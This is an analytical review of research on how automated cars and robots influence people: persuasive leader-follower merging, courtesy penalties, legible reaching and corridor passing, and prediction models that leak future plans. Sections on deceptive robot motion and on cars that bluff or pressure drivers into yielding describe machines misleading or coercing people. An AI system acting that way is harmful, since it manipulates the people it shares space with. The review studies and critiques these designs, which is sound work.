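*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) describes an automated car that tries to change what another driver intends to do at an intersection without traffic lights. Either driver can be a "leader", who expects the other to yield and goes ahead, or a "follower", who prepares for the worst the other might do and gives way. In the model, the other driver watches how the automated car moves, judges which of the two it is, and tends to take the opposite role.

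The automated car can therefore move like a leader early on so that the driver becomes a follower. Its plan allows for the driver being either a leader or a follower now, and either one after seeing the first part of the manoeuvre. A safety constraint limits the probability that the cars get too close. In simulation, the car changed the driver's intention without breaking that constraint.

He and colleagues describe this as promoting cooperation, but the automated car gets most of the benefit. Both vehicles are trying to cross as fast as they safely can, and the automated car aims to reach the line first because whoever does so has the right of way. The driver may gain something from a quick resolution, since two hesitant drivers can waste more time than either would lose by yielding. The driver still wants to cross quickly, but changes their plan because their belief about what the automated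 car will do has changed.

### Efficiency at whose expense?

Sadigh and colleagues argue that cars that just keep out of everyone's way are "defensive and opaque". A car waiting for a gap gives other drivers little sign of its planned move, which edging over would make obvious. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues report that their planner is more efficient than one that treats people as moving obstacles. In the 2020 overview, Sadigh adds that the resulting behaviour is more assertive and in many settings safer.

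The claim about efficiency is easy to believe, because the planner can do everything the more cautious car can and more, provided its predictions are good. The user study partly supports the claim that people understand these cars. When the car backed up, more drivers went first, so they probably took it as an invitation. Braking for a car that cuts in is weaker evidence, because a driver will brake for anything that suddenly fills the lane ahead, even without understanding why it is there.

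The main objection to cutting in is that the car takes space from careful drivers and gives it to careless ones. The manoeuvre works because the other driver doesn't want to crash, which the learned reward function represents as a weight on closeness. The larger the weight, the more reliably the driver makes room. Sadigh and colleagues lowered this weight to model distracted drivers, and the car backed off from them. Leaving more room for someone who is looking at a phone is sensible in itself.

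In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) observed that as engineers got better at optimising cars, the cars' behaviour was generally shifting from too conservative to too aggressive. They attributed this to a "purely selfish cost" and proposed penalising the car for the trouble it causes the other driver.

Slowing a driver by a second or two may well be a fair trade if it clears a queue. People cut in on each other all the time, somebody has to give way when a road is full, and a car that waits forever delays its passengers and everyone queuing behind it. The planner is hard to defend on those grounds, though, because it never checks whether the trade is fair and cuts in whether the driver's penalty for braking is 3 or 60.

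Researchers also know little about what drivers think of such cars. According to *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), most evaluations run in simulation without human drivers and measure things such as the car's speed, safety margins and computing time. Some drivers may stop cooperating. Sagheb and colleagues found that, over repeated encounters, people learned to avoid or ignore robots that had influenced them at first.

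## A car charged for the trouble it causes other drivers

An engineer can leave a car's model of other drivers alone and change what the car gains by using it. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun and colleagues keep the leader-follower planner but add a penalty for making the other driver worse off. The car picks the plan with the lowest total of

C_self + λ · max(0, C_H − C_alt)

C_self is the car's own cost, which covers safety, speed, comfort and distance from its goal. C_H is the driver's cost under the car's plan, after the driver has responded to it. C_alt is the driver's cost in a baseline, and the weight λ sets how heavily the difference between C_H and C_alt counts.

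In the earlier example of cutting in, the car gained 5 and the driver lost 3 by braking, or 60 with a lorry close behind. With λ = 1 and a baseline in which the driver loses nothing, cutting in is now worth 5 − 3 = 2 to the car in the ordinary case, so it still cuts in. With the lorry there, it is worth 5 − 60 = −55, so the car waits, whereas the original planner cut in both times.

Because of the cut-off at zero, the car earns no reward for leaving the driver better off than the baseline. Sun and colleagues defend this with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than gains. If the baseline is the driver's reference point, they argue, the car should give more weight to avoiding extra inconvenience than to doing favours. This is a good reason to count a favour for less than an equal harm, but a weaker reason to ignore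 it entirely, since gains still matter to people in prospect theory.

### The three baselines

Sun and colleagues try three versions of C_alt:

- **Car absent:** the driver's lowest possible cost if the car were not on the road at all.
- **Car fully helpful:** the driver's lowest possible cost if the car did everything it could for them, such as braking to let them change lanes.
- **Car continuing as before:** the driver's lowest possible cost if the car kept doing what it was just doing, such as holding its speed.

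They call the first "very generous" to the driver and doubt the second is fair, because the car may have a passenger whose needs also count.

Suppose a car and a driver are heading for the same stretch of road, and the car will get there first if it holds its speed. Going first causes 2 units of trouble for the car and 5 for the driver. Waiting causes 6 for the car and leaves the driver with 2, the same as if the car were absent.

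| Car's choice | Car's own cost | Driver's cost | Penalty, car-absent baseline (2) | Penalty, continuing baseline (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes first | 2 | 5 | 3λ | 0 |
| Waits | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting totals 6 under either baseline. Going first totals 2 + 3λ under the car-absent baseline, so the car goes first only if λ is below 4/3. Under the continuing baseline, going first totals 2, so the car goes first whatever the value of λ.

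The baseline makes this difference only because of the cut-off at zero. Without the cut-off, waiting would give the car a bonus of 3λ under the continuing baseline, and the car would again go first only if λ were below 4/3. In general, C_alt is the same for every plan the car compares, so subtracting it can't change which plan the car chooses unless the cut-off applies to some of them.

With the fully helpful baseline, the cut-off never applies, because nothing else the car could do would leave the driver better off. The car therefore chooses exactly as if it had added λ times the driver's whole cost to its own. Sun and colleagues rejected that simpler rule, arguing that it would penalise the car for costs it didn't cause and might make it too conservative. The car-absent baseline also leads to the same choices as the simpler rule whenever the car can only get in the driver's way.

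The continuing baseline does differ, but it can leave a lot of trouble uncharged. If being made to wait were rated 50 for the driver instead of 5, the baseline would also rise to 50, and the car would still go first. The formula as written also resets this baseline every time the car replans, so once the car has started to push in, "what it was just doing" may well be pushing in.

None of the three is neutral, because road users "cannot choose not to act" (*Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, 2023).

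### Merges and turns in simulation

Sun and colleagues tried the penalty on a simulated road at one-tenth scale, with the car planning one second ahead. In the first merge, a selfish car merged with a small gap, and the other driver braked. As λ rose, the car left more room, until the other driver could keep a steady speed. When both cars started slightly faster, the selfish car accelerated to get in front, while the courteous one slowed down and merged behind.

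In the left-turn scenario, the selfish car immediately cut across the path of a driver going straight, forcing the driver to brake. The courteous car waited in the middle of the intersection until the driver had passed. The three baselines are the same in these scenarios because in each of them the driver would have kept going.

The baselines give different results when a driver wants to turn right and the automated car is coming straight on from the left. The driver would have turned immediately if the car had been absent or fully helpful, so under those two baselines the courteous car braked and let them go. Under the continuing baseline the car went first, because the driver would have had to slow down anyway if it had held its speed. If the driver is coming out of a side road, the usual rules of the road would also require them to let the car go first, so the baseline that looks most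 selfish sometimes gives the most conventional result.

In the last scenario, the courteous car's lane was blocked, and it had to use the oncoming lane to get past. With a high courtesy weight and the fully helpful baseline, it waited for the oncoming driver. When there was another car behind it, it backed up to stop that car from getting in the oncoming driver's way. The penalty covered only the oncoming driver, so it left out the delay to the car behind. Sun and colleagues concede that this behavior may not be practical on real roads.

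### Courtesy in recorded driving

Sun and colleagues tested whether people drive courteously using 153 left lane changes from NGSIM's public traffic recordings of Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California. They applied inverse reinforcement learning to 100 of these to learn two cost functions, one purely selfish and one with the courtesy term added, then planned the other 53 lane changes with each. The courteous version came closer to the paths people had driven and left more room for the driver behind. They plot both comparisons but don't state the size of either difference.

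The courtesy term received a weight of 98,900, against 1 for distance from the target lane. These terms have different units, so the ratio doesn't measure how courteous people are. Adding courtesy also reduced the weight on keeping to the speed limit from 20,800 to 196 and raised the weight on avoiding jerky acceleration from 580 to 67,000. The features probably overlap. For example, a driver might leave a large gap out of courtesy or to avoid being hit from behind. If the features do overlap, the same recordings could support quite different accounts of what drivers want.

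In *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) looked for courtesy in 219 recorded encounters at three roundabouts. They redefined courtesy as keeping the other driver's predicted behaviour close to what it would have been without the car. They estimated each driver's mix of courtesy, self-interest and "confidence", a preference for making the other driver more predictable.

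| Roundabout | Encounters | Share of time courtesy dominated, entering drivers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, stop signs | 168 | 49% |
| United States, yield signs | 25 | 31% |
| Germany, yield signs | 26 | 14.4% |

Using each driver's estimated mix of self-interest and courtesy, instead of pure self-interest, cut the error in reproducing one second of driving by 18.9% for drivers entering the first roundabout and by 3.4% for those already on it. Assuming pure courtesy increased the error for both groups. Courtesy dominated 43% of the time among drivers already on the first roundabout, who had right of way, so people seem to drive with some courtesy even when they don't have to yield. The differences between signs and between countries are based on about 25 encounters each. The method also infers motives from speed, so it classifies a driver who speeds off the roundabout as courteous for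 clearing the way, though they may just have been in a hurry.

In a simulation from the same paper, a courteous car that was already ahead sped up to leave the other driver more space, so courtesy need not mean giving way. Over the recorded starting positions, cars that optimised only for courtesy kept 10.26 metres away on average and finished the encounter in 4.38 seconds, compared with 8.74 metres and 4.63 seconds for selfish cars.

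### Measuring changes in motion

The newer definition of courtesy doesn't measure how much a driver minds being disturbed. Schaefer, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Neural Network Gradients within Trajectory Optimization for Proactive Human-Robot Interactions*, use a similar measure for a robot crossing a crowd. Their software predicts each pedestrian's path with and without accounting for the robot's plan, and penalises plans that make the two predictions differ. In simulated crowds of ten, their robot stayed about a metre from the nearest person, while robots using other planners came within about 10 centimetres. Their robot sometimes waited for someone to pass instead of making a detour. Schaefer and colleagues left tests with people for future work.

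Other researchers use such comparisons to analyse traffic. In *Interpretable Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles via Counterfactual Responsibility*, Hsu, Leung and colleagues (2023) measure how far each road user takes others' welfare into account by asking what would have happened otherwise. They use the results to make a prediction model easier to interpret.

In *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025) change a car's recorded movements, or delete the car, and measure how much the predicted paths of everyone else shift. They asked five people to choose the more interactive scene in each of 1,000 pairs, then trained a model on the answers to rank the rest. Their best measure had a correlation of just over 0.82 with that ranking, while simple rules, such as the distance to the nearest car, stayed below 0.3. With their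 main prediction model, all eight baselines they tried, including deleting the car, gave correlations between 0.80 and 0.83. So the choice of baseline hardly matters for finding scenes in which cars affect each other, even though it determined which car went first in the right turn. Ding and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to instability in the prediction model.

A change in motion isn't necessarily a harm. If a robot held a door open, people would walk through without stopping, and Schaefer and colleagues' planner would penalise the robot for changing their paths. The size of a change also doesn't show how harmful it is. Braking by a given amount changes a driver's speed equally whether or not there is a lorry behind, but it can be more dangerous when there is.

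Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, still measure responsibility by changes in motion rather than by drivers' objectives. They object that a planner built on other people's objectives has to infer them, which is an unsolved problem with many road users, and has to assume that people pursue them nearly optimally. Such objectives also mix safety with effort and personal preference. Their model learns from recorded traffic how far each driver departs from their desired motion to keep everyone safe. Suppose two cars must slow down by a total of 6 units, with d₁ and d₂ as their shares, and the model gives the second car's squared share twice the weight of the first's. Minimising d₁² + 2d₂² subject to d₁ + d₂ = 6 gives 4 units to the first car and 2 to the second, so the first car takes more of the responsibility.

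This approach needs a baseline too. Remy and colleagues allow the "desired" motion to be either a constant speed or the best route with nobody else around, which are close to the continuing and car-absent baselines. *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (2025) credits each party for how much it reduces a conflict compared with keeping the velocity it had a moment earlier, so a car that was speeding towards someone gets credit for slowing down.

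### What drivers notice

Neither kind of measure includes drivers' own accounts of the encounter. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov had ten pairs of people drive through a merge in virtual reality. They told participants that their partner was always driving the other car. In half of the trials, the other car was actually automated and ran Sadigh and colleagues' planner without a courtesy penalty.

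The automated car did nearly as well as a person by the usual standards. Collisions occurred in about 3% of trials with it and 1% of trials between people, but the difference was not statistically significant. Who went first changed only slightly. However, participants spent significantly longer looking at the automated car, which the researchers took as a sign of mental effort, and they reported feeling safe less often after the merge. Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently. Several described the automated ones as aggressive or hard to predict, and one complained that the car "didn't know what he wanted to do".

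This is limited evidence against the idea that drivers find these cars easy to understand. Most participants were students or researchers at Delft University of Technology, the simulated cars had no rear-view mirrors, and Scarì and colleagues had to retune the planner for their simulator. The question about colours may also have prompted people to remember differences.

A courtesy penalty might help with the aggression, since it makes the car leave larger gaps. It wouldn't necessarily help with the uncertainty, because the driver's cost function in Sun and colleagues' simulations covers safety, speed, comfort and distance from the goal, but not the effort of working out what the other car is about to do.

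The closest test of a considerate machine with real people used a robot that shared their walking space. In *Model of Spatial Human-Agent Interaction with Consideration for Others* (2026), participants heading for a pole curved further out of their way when the robot's "consideration" setting was 0.001 than when it was 0.005 or 0.01. Detours at the two higher settings did not differ significantly, so a moderate amount of consideration may bring most of the benefit.

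### What the penalty misses

The car can charge itself only for costs included in its model of the driver, and Sun and colleagues assume that the car has the driver's true cost function. In the table, with the car-absent baseline and λ = 1, the car calculates a total of 5 for going first and 6 for waiting, so it goes first. But if the driver is late for a hospital appointment and their true cost of being made to wait is 9, the true total for going first is 2 + (9 − 2) = 9, and the car should have waited.

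Choosing the weight is difficult even when the costs are right. Learning λ from recorded drivers would make the car about as courteous as they are, but Sun and colleagues think people may not want that. They suggest a higher weight, particularly for a car with no passengers. They also leave open how to be courteous to many drivers at once. If the car simply adds up the penalties, a merge that raises each of ten drivers' costs by 1 unit carries a penalty of 10λ. In heavy traffic, a car with a high weight could then be stuck in its lane almost as badly as one that expects nobody to make room.

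A car that always defers also invites people to take advantage of it. Scarì and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers followed automated cars more closely or accepted shorter gaps around them. The penalty does not discourage this, because a driver who gains by pushing in is no worse off than in the baseline.

Finally, the penalty permits any influence that doesn't raise the driver's cost. Suppose two lanes are equally good for a driver, and an automated car edges over to make the driver take the left one, leaving the right one free. The driver's cost is the same as in the baseline, so the penalty is zero at any weight, even though the car acted to change what the driver did. On the road, this may be harmless if the lanes really are equally good for the driver. A recommender could pass a similar test by changing what its users like, if the test scored the result by their new tastes.

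## Robot motion designed to show where the robot is going

A courtesy penalty doesn't necessarily make a car's next move easier to guess. Roboticists have separately studied how a robot can move so that people can tell where it is going, often using robot arms. Suppose two cups stand close together and a robot reaches for the one on the right. If its hand takes the shortest path, someone watching may not know which cup it is heading for until halfway through the reach. If the hand swings out to the right first, they can tell almost at once.

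Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two easily confused properties. Motion is **legible** if someone who doesn't know the robot's goal can quickly and confidently infer it from the motion. It is **predictable** if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. The shortest path to the right-hand cup is predictable but not very legible, and the swing makes the motion more legible but less predictable. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to handwriting, since people write more neatly for other readers than in a diary.

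### Scoring a reach

To plan legible motion, a robot needs a model of the person watching. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, so they favour whichever goal would make its motion so far look efficient. Let S be the point where the hand started, Q the point it has reached, and V_G the lowest cost of getting from a given point to goal G. The cost could be the length of the path, for example. The observer's probability for G is then

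P(G | motion so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q))

where P(G) is the probability they gave it before the hand moved. The exponent measures how much closer the hand has come to G. Suppose both cups were equally likely and 4 units away at the start, and the hand is now 2 units from the right-hand cup and 3 from the left-hand one. It has made 2 units of progress towards the first and 1 towards the second, so the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of e²/(e² + e), or about 0.73.

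The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal G\* over the whole motion, with a weight f(t) that is larger at the beginning:

legibility = ∫ P(G\* | motion up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The planner gives more weight to early recognition because the goal of any reach is obvious by the end. For example, it might check three moments and give them weights of 3, 2 and 1.

| Reach | Early (weight 3) | Middle (weight 2) | Late (weight 1) | Score |
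|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Exaggerated | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The direct reach scores (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9)/6 = 0.60. The planner starts from the most predictable path and keeps bending it in whichever direction raises the score, so it finds the exaggerated reach without any rule about exaggeration. With three cups in a row, it would reach straight for the middle one, because leaning either way would suggest an outer cup. It may take the hand closer to an obstacle than people expect if that helps them tell two goals apart.

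This is R(a, g(a)) again, except that g predicts what a person will believe instead of what they will do.

### When exaggeration goes too far

The observer model leaves out how wasteful the motion has been so far, because that waste counts equally whichever cup the robot is reaching for and so cancels out. With two cups, the score therefore keeps rising however wide the swing gets, even though a real person might conclude that the arm was broken.

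Dragan and Srinivasa deal with this by capping the cost of the whole path. They tested seven caps on videos of a moving dot and collected 297 usable responses. Legibility rose until the cap reached 40, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the motion. They were more confident about the dot's goal, and more often right, with a cap of 40 than with no exaggeration or a cap of 320. At 320, they were also more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

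*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) adds to the observer model the hypothesis that the robot is doing something the observer hasn't thought of. Suppose an odd path gives the right-hand cup a weight of 100 and the left-hand cup a weight of 1. With only those two hypotheses, the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 99%. Adding "something else" with a weight of 99 lowers that to 50%.

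### Watching a robot and working with one

In the original user study, Dragan and her co-authors recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants imagined the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Legible motion averaged 6.75 on a score that combined the speed and accuracy of their guesses, compared with 5.73 for direct motion and 2.5 for random guessing. Direct motion matched people's expectations better, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

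Both effects were small, and people expected HERB's direct reach no more than its exaggerated one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, and each imagined a different path for a different reason. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. The method depends on knowing what an observer considers efficient, which may vary from person to person when the robot is unfamiliar.

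People watching a video only have to guess the robot's goal. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people act on their guesses while preparing tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which cup it was reaching for and collect the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with legible motion, predictable motion and "functional" motion, which only has to reach the goal without hitting anything. All three types of motion took the same amount of time.

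When the cups were close together, people identified the right one 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference. The time to finish an order didn't fall significantly even with the cups close together, partly because some participants looked back at the robot to check their guess. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion. Functional motion performed worst, but the researchers had deliberately given it the least legible of a small set of paths, so an ordinary planner might do better.

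The participants also tended to rate the legible motion as *more* predictable than the direct one. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people were confusing how easily they could coordinate with the robot with how well its motion matched their expectations. They showed videos of both motions to 16 people who weren't making tea, and about 70% chose the direct motion as the one they had expected.

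### Passing a robot in a corridor

Someone walking towards a robot in a corridor needs to know which side it will pass on, and usually doesn't care about its destination. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) compared motion that signals the passing side with motion that signals the destination. Forty-five people walked up and down a corridor two metres wide while a robot came the other way. The researchers measured how early the person and the robot were on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart, and how much of the avoidance the robot did.

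| What the robot's motion was meant to show | How long before the closest approach the gap was settled | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 9% |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 s | 14% |
| A side chosen at random | 1.22 s | 18% |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 19% |
| The side on which they were already starting to pass | 1.63 s | 23% |

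Showing the destination didn't help, perhaps because the robot always went to the far end of the corridor and people could see that for themselves. People changed speed less abruptly around all three robots that showed a side than around the one that showed nothing.

The robot that chose a side at random is the best test of signalling alone, because the other two signalling robots also adapted to the person. People rated it no more competent than the robot that didn't signal (both averaged 5.05 out of 9), while the two adaptive robots averaged 5.66 and 5.75. Participants may have cared more about the robot adapting to them than about knowing where it was going. The timing measure also can't show that they understood the signal, since a robot that veers early widens the expected gap even if the person doesn't respond. When Goyal and colleagues asked people whether they could quickly tell where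 the robot was trying to go, the answers did not differ significantly between robots.

A second group of 45 people listened to a recording and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. The gap still settled earlier with the two adaptive robots, at 1.78 and 2.35 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds for the robot that signalled nothing. The distracted walkers' ratings of the three robots did not differ significantly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that people may have reacted to movement at the edge of their attention without working out what the robot intended.

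### Why few people object to legible motion

Under Ward and colleagues' test, a robot that exaggerates its reach intends to change what the person beside it believes, because it would take the shorter path if the person were certain to identify the cup anyway. This is still about the least controversial influence in robotics, because the person learns something true sooner and then decides what to do about it. In the tea study, the robot and the person also shared the goal of finishing the order.

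The same reasoning applies to a car that makes it obvious it is stopping for a pedestrian. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) describes a planner that does this to induce the pedestrian to cross. The pedestrian gets a safe chance to cross but can still stay on the kerb. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a robot that helps someone with a task has no goal of its own, so its motion shows its estimate of the user's goal, which gives the user a chance to correct it.

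*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) lists earlier findings that legible motion can also improve people's comfort, trust and sense of safety. But the people making tea felt about equally safe with legible and predictable motion.

### The same formula with the sign changed

A planner that makes an observer's belief in the true goal as weak as possible produces deceptive motion. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, proposed a mathematical model of such motion, and their longer *Deceptive robot motion* (2015) gives the formula. The planner minimises

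∫ P(G\* | motion up to t) dt

using the same observer model as before. Apart from the missing weight on early moments, this is the legibility score with the sign changed. Suppose the hand first moves towards the wrong cup, so that the true goal's probability is 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.9. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the legibility score is 0.37. Of the three reaches, a legible planner would rank this one last and a deceptive planner would rank it first.

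In one study, 12 people played a game in which they had to grab the bottle the robot was reaching for. The robot moved directly in two practice rounds, then feinted. Afterwards, people rated it a better opponent but trusted it less. Only seven thought it had deceived them on purpose. Three of the others assumed the arm had to move that way for mechanical reasons.

In another study, people encountered a moving dot six times. A dot that always feinted fooled everybody the first time but became less effective. A dot that feinted the first time and then chose randomly between feints and honest motion fooled people more often overall, because the honest moves kept them believing its signals. A designer who checks whether each signal is true on its own could therefore miss that the true signals make the false ones more effective.

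The observer model can also help prevent deception, because a robot can use it to check whether its ordinary motion would accidentally mislead someone, as the functional motion did in the tea study. One participant in that study said the robot had "tricked me", although its planner did not take into account what anyone would think.

### Is a true signal enough?

Truthfulness may not be enough to make influence acceptable, because a car that edges over the line before cutting in may also be giving a true signal. *Interact, Instruct to Improve* (2025) cites earlier work in which an automated car showed its intention by moving sideways in several steps, which significantly increased its rate of successful lane changes. A higher success rate is good for the car's passengers, but it doesn't show whether other drivers were glad to make room.

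In the earlier example of cutting in, the driver lost 3 by braking and 100 in a crash. A driver who sees a 1% chance that the car will move over expects to lose 1 by holding speed, so they hold it. Once the car edges over and they put the chance at 90%, they expect to lose 90, so they brake. Their new belief may be accurate, and braking is their own decision, but holding speed has become so much worse than braking that they hardly have a choice.

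A defender of truthful signals can reply that the pressure comes from the merge, not from the signal. If the car was going to merge regardless of what the driver did, signalling early gives the driver time to brake gently, and hiding the plan would make a crash more likely. On this view, anyone who objects to the merge should penalise the car for merging, as the courtesy penalty does.

This is a good reply if the car's plan doesn't depend on the driver's reaction. The robot in the tea study was going to pick up the same cup whatever the participant believed. But an influence-aware car may move over only because it expects the driver to brake, and would back off if they didn't. Its signal that it is coming in then turns out to be true only if the driver believes it and brakes. A successful bluff would therefore pass a test that only compares the signal with what the car did next.

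Not every false signal seems wrong. Footballers often feint, and one player in the bottle game trusted the robot as much as before because it had broken no rules. Players know that feints are part of the game, but drivers haven't agreed to be misled. The corridor study raises a different problem, because people who react to a signal without noticing it haven't really used it to make a decision. Still, people move aside for each other almost as automatically, and few would call that manipulation.

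For the cups, it seems enough that the motion is truthful, because the goal is fixed and knowing it can only help. For a lane change, it also matters what the car will do if the driver behind refuses to yield. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a car that starts to change lanes, estimates whether that driver means to yield or pass, and continues only once the driver shows that they are yielding. This makes its movement closer to a request than a threat, but the driver may not be able to tell, because a car that won't back off can edge over in the same way.

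## Planners that trust a wrong prediction of yielding

A car that cuts in depends on the other driver braking, and its prediction that the driver will brake may be wrong. In the earlier example, the car gained 5 if the driver braked and lost 100 if the driver held speed, while waiting was worth 0. If the driver fails to brake with probability p, cutting in is worth on average

5(1 − p) − 100p = 5 − 105p

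This drops below zero when p exceeds 5/105, or about 4.8%, so a human model that is right 19 times out of 20 is not quite accurate enough. If a crash counted as −1,000, which is probably closer to how most people would rate it, the limit would be about 0.5%.

### How a search finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a car compares ten ways of cutting in on a driver who would not yield to any of them. For each one, the human model has a 5% chance of wrongly predicting that the driver will yield. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The planner chooses the manoeuvre with the best predicted result, so it acts on a wrong prediction whenever the model makes one. If each such mistake carries a loss of 100, the average loss is about 40. With the same human model, a planner that considered only one manoeuvre would have an average loss of 5, about an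 eighth as much.

The opposite error does much less harm. If the model wrongly predicts that a driver will hold speed, the car waits and misses a gain of 5. It also gets no evidence that the prediction was wrong, because it doesn't try the manoeuvre.

In practice, prediction errors tend to occur together. A model that misclassifies a distracted driver as attentive may well mispredict the driver's response to all ten manoeuvres. If errors always coincided like this, the chance of acting on one would fall back to 5%. However, many planners consider far more than ten manoeuvres.

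A search can be too optimistic even when the model's forecasts are accurate. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. The first leads to +10 or −10 with equal probability, and the second to +6 or +4. The second is better on average and in the worst case. But a search for the best sequence of actions and events will pick the first, because the best sequence contains the +10. Such a search treats other people's cooperation as something the planner can choose.

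Villaflor and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which a car followed another that half the time braked hard at the last moment. A planner set to aim for the highest score in its training data crashed every time the car in front braked. Their planner predicts several ways the traffic might respond to each plan, then chooses the plan whose worst predicted outcome is best. It never crashed, and it scored 78.5, against 78.6 for the best of the controllers that supplied the training data. In a simulated town with dense traffic, it completed 96.3% of its routes, against 89.0% for a planner that searched optimistically.

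In the cut-in, this worst-case rule makes the car wait whenever "holds speed" is among the predicted responses. A planner that allowed for every possible refusal would freeze, like the robots that predict nobody will make room. Villaflor and colleagues' planner considers only a small set of responses learned from data, so it waits less often, but it is safe only if the data include refusals.

Recorded driving contains few encounters that went badly. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) examines video models that predict how a traffic scene will unfold. When given the start of clips that ended in a collision, models trained on ordinary driving tended to predict safe endings, so a dangerous manoeuvre could look as safe as a cautious one. The paper proposes adding real accident videos to the training data.

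### Seeing a car go first and making it go first

Even a large and representative set of recordings can mislead a planner about who will yield. Suppose 100 recordings show a driver waiting to pull out as another driver approaches. In 20, the approaching driver slows down for their own reasons, and the waiting driver goes first. In the other 80, the approaching driver keeps going, and the waiting driver stays put. Because the approaching driver slowed down in every recording where the waiting driver pulled out, a model fitted to these recordings will predict that approaching drivers always slow down for a car that pulls out. If an automated car pulls out in all 100 cases, 20 drivers will slow down as before, but the other 80 will have to notice the car and brake in time.

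Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, show that this problem affects a common way of predicting traffic. In conditional behaviour prediction, as Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) define it in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, a model takes a possible future path for one car and predicts what the others will do given that path. It learns

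p(driver's path | car's path)

from recordings in which both parties were reacting to each other. The car's path is therefore evidence about the driver, since people tend to go ahead when they can see that the other person is letting them. A planner needs a different quantity,

p(driver's path | do(car's path))

where "do" means that the car follows the path regardless of how the driver behaves. Tang and colleagues call predicting this **interventional behaviour prediction**. The conditional forecast describes a driver who, in effect, knows the car's whole plan in advance. A real driver can react only to what the car has done so far.

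The toy example has a human-driven car and a robot car heading for the same point, each 15 metres away. The human is travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, so the robot would normally give way. Instead, it accelerates at 5 metres per second squared until it reaches 10 metres per second. The simulated human follows a standard car-following rule, with some random variation, and yields when the robot car is due to arrive first.

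If the human held their speed, the two cars would reach the point within about a tenth of a second of each other. The human also gets little warning, because under the model's right-of-way rule the robot becomes the car due to arrive first only after nearly a second of the manoeuvre, when the human is just 7 or 8 metres from the point.

In the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. In the simulated traffic it describes, a slower car accelerates like this mainly when the other car is already slowing down. When Tang and colleagues ran the robot's plan regardless, the human sometimes failed to yield, and otherwise started braking much later than forecast. The comparison used 10,000 simulated trials. Tang and colleagues plot how close the cars came but don't give a collision rate, so the example shows that the forecast is overconfident but not how often the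 plan would end in a crash.

### A leak from the future in Trajectron++

Tang and colleagues used nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, to examine whether Trajectron++, a widely used prediction model, has this flaw. Trajectron++ can take the automated car's future path as input, and one input channel summarises the whole path before the model predicts anyone's first movement. The car's movements five seconds from now can therefore affect the model's forecast of what another driver will do in the next second.

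They split the car's six-second future path into three parts and measured how much each part improved the forecast for the first two seconds. They used Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over every combination of the other parts. The later parts should contribute nothing, because drivers can't react to movements that haven't happened yet.

| Part of the car's future path | Improvement with the original model | Improvement with the channel blocked |
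|---|---|---|
| First 2 seconds | 0.0148 | 0.0053 |
| Next 2 seconds | 0.0049 | 0.0000 |
| Last 2 seconds | 0.0044 | 0.0000 |

The figures are average reductions in the error in predicted positions. In the original model, almost two-fifths of the benefit came from movements that had not yet happened. The average reductions are small, and individual reductions vary greatly between scenes, probably because cars in most recordings hardly affect each other.

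Blocking the channel removed the leak but lowered the model's score on one standard test, which measures how probable the model rated the true paths. The original model scored 13.4% better than a version that was not given the car's plan, while the repaired model scored only 4.8% better. Both reduced the average distance from the true path by 6.9%. A competition judged on the first score would favour the model with the leak, so Tang and colleagues propose that benchmarks admit only models that pass the test for leaks.

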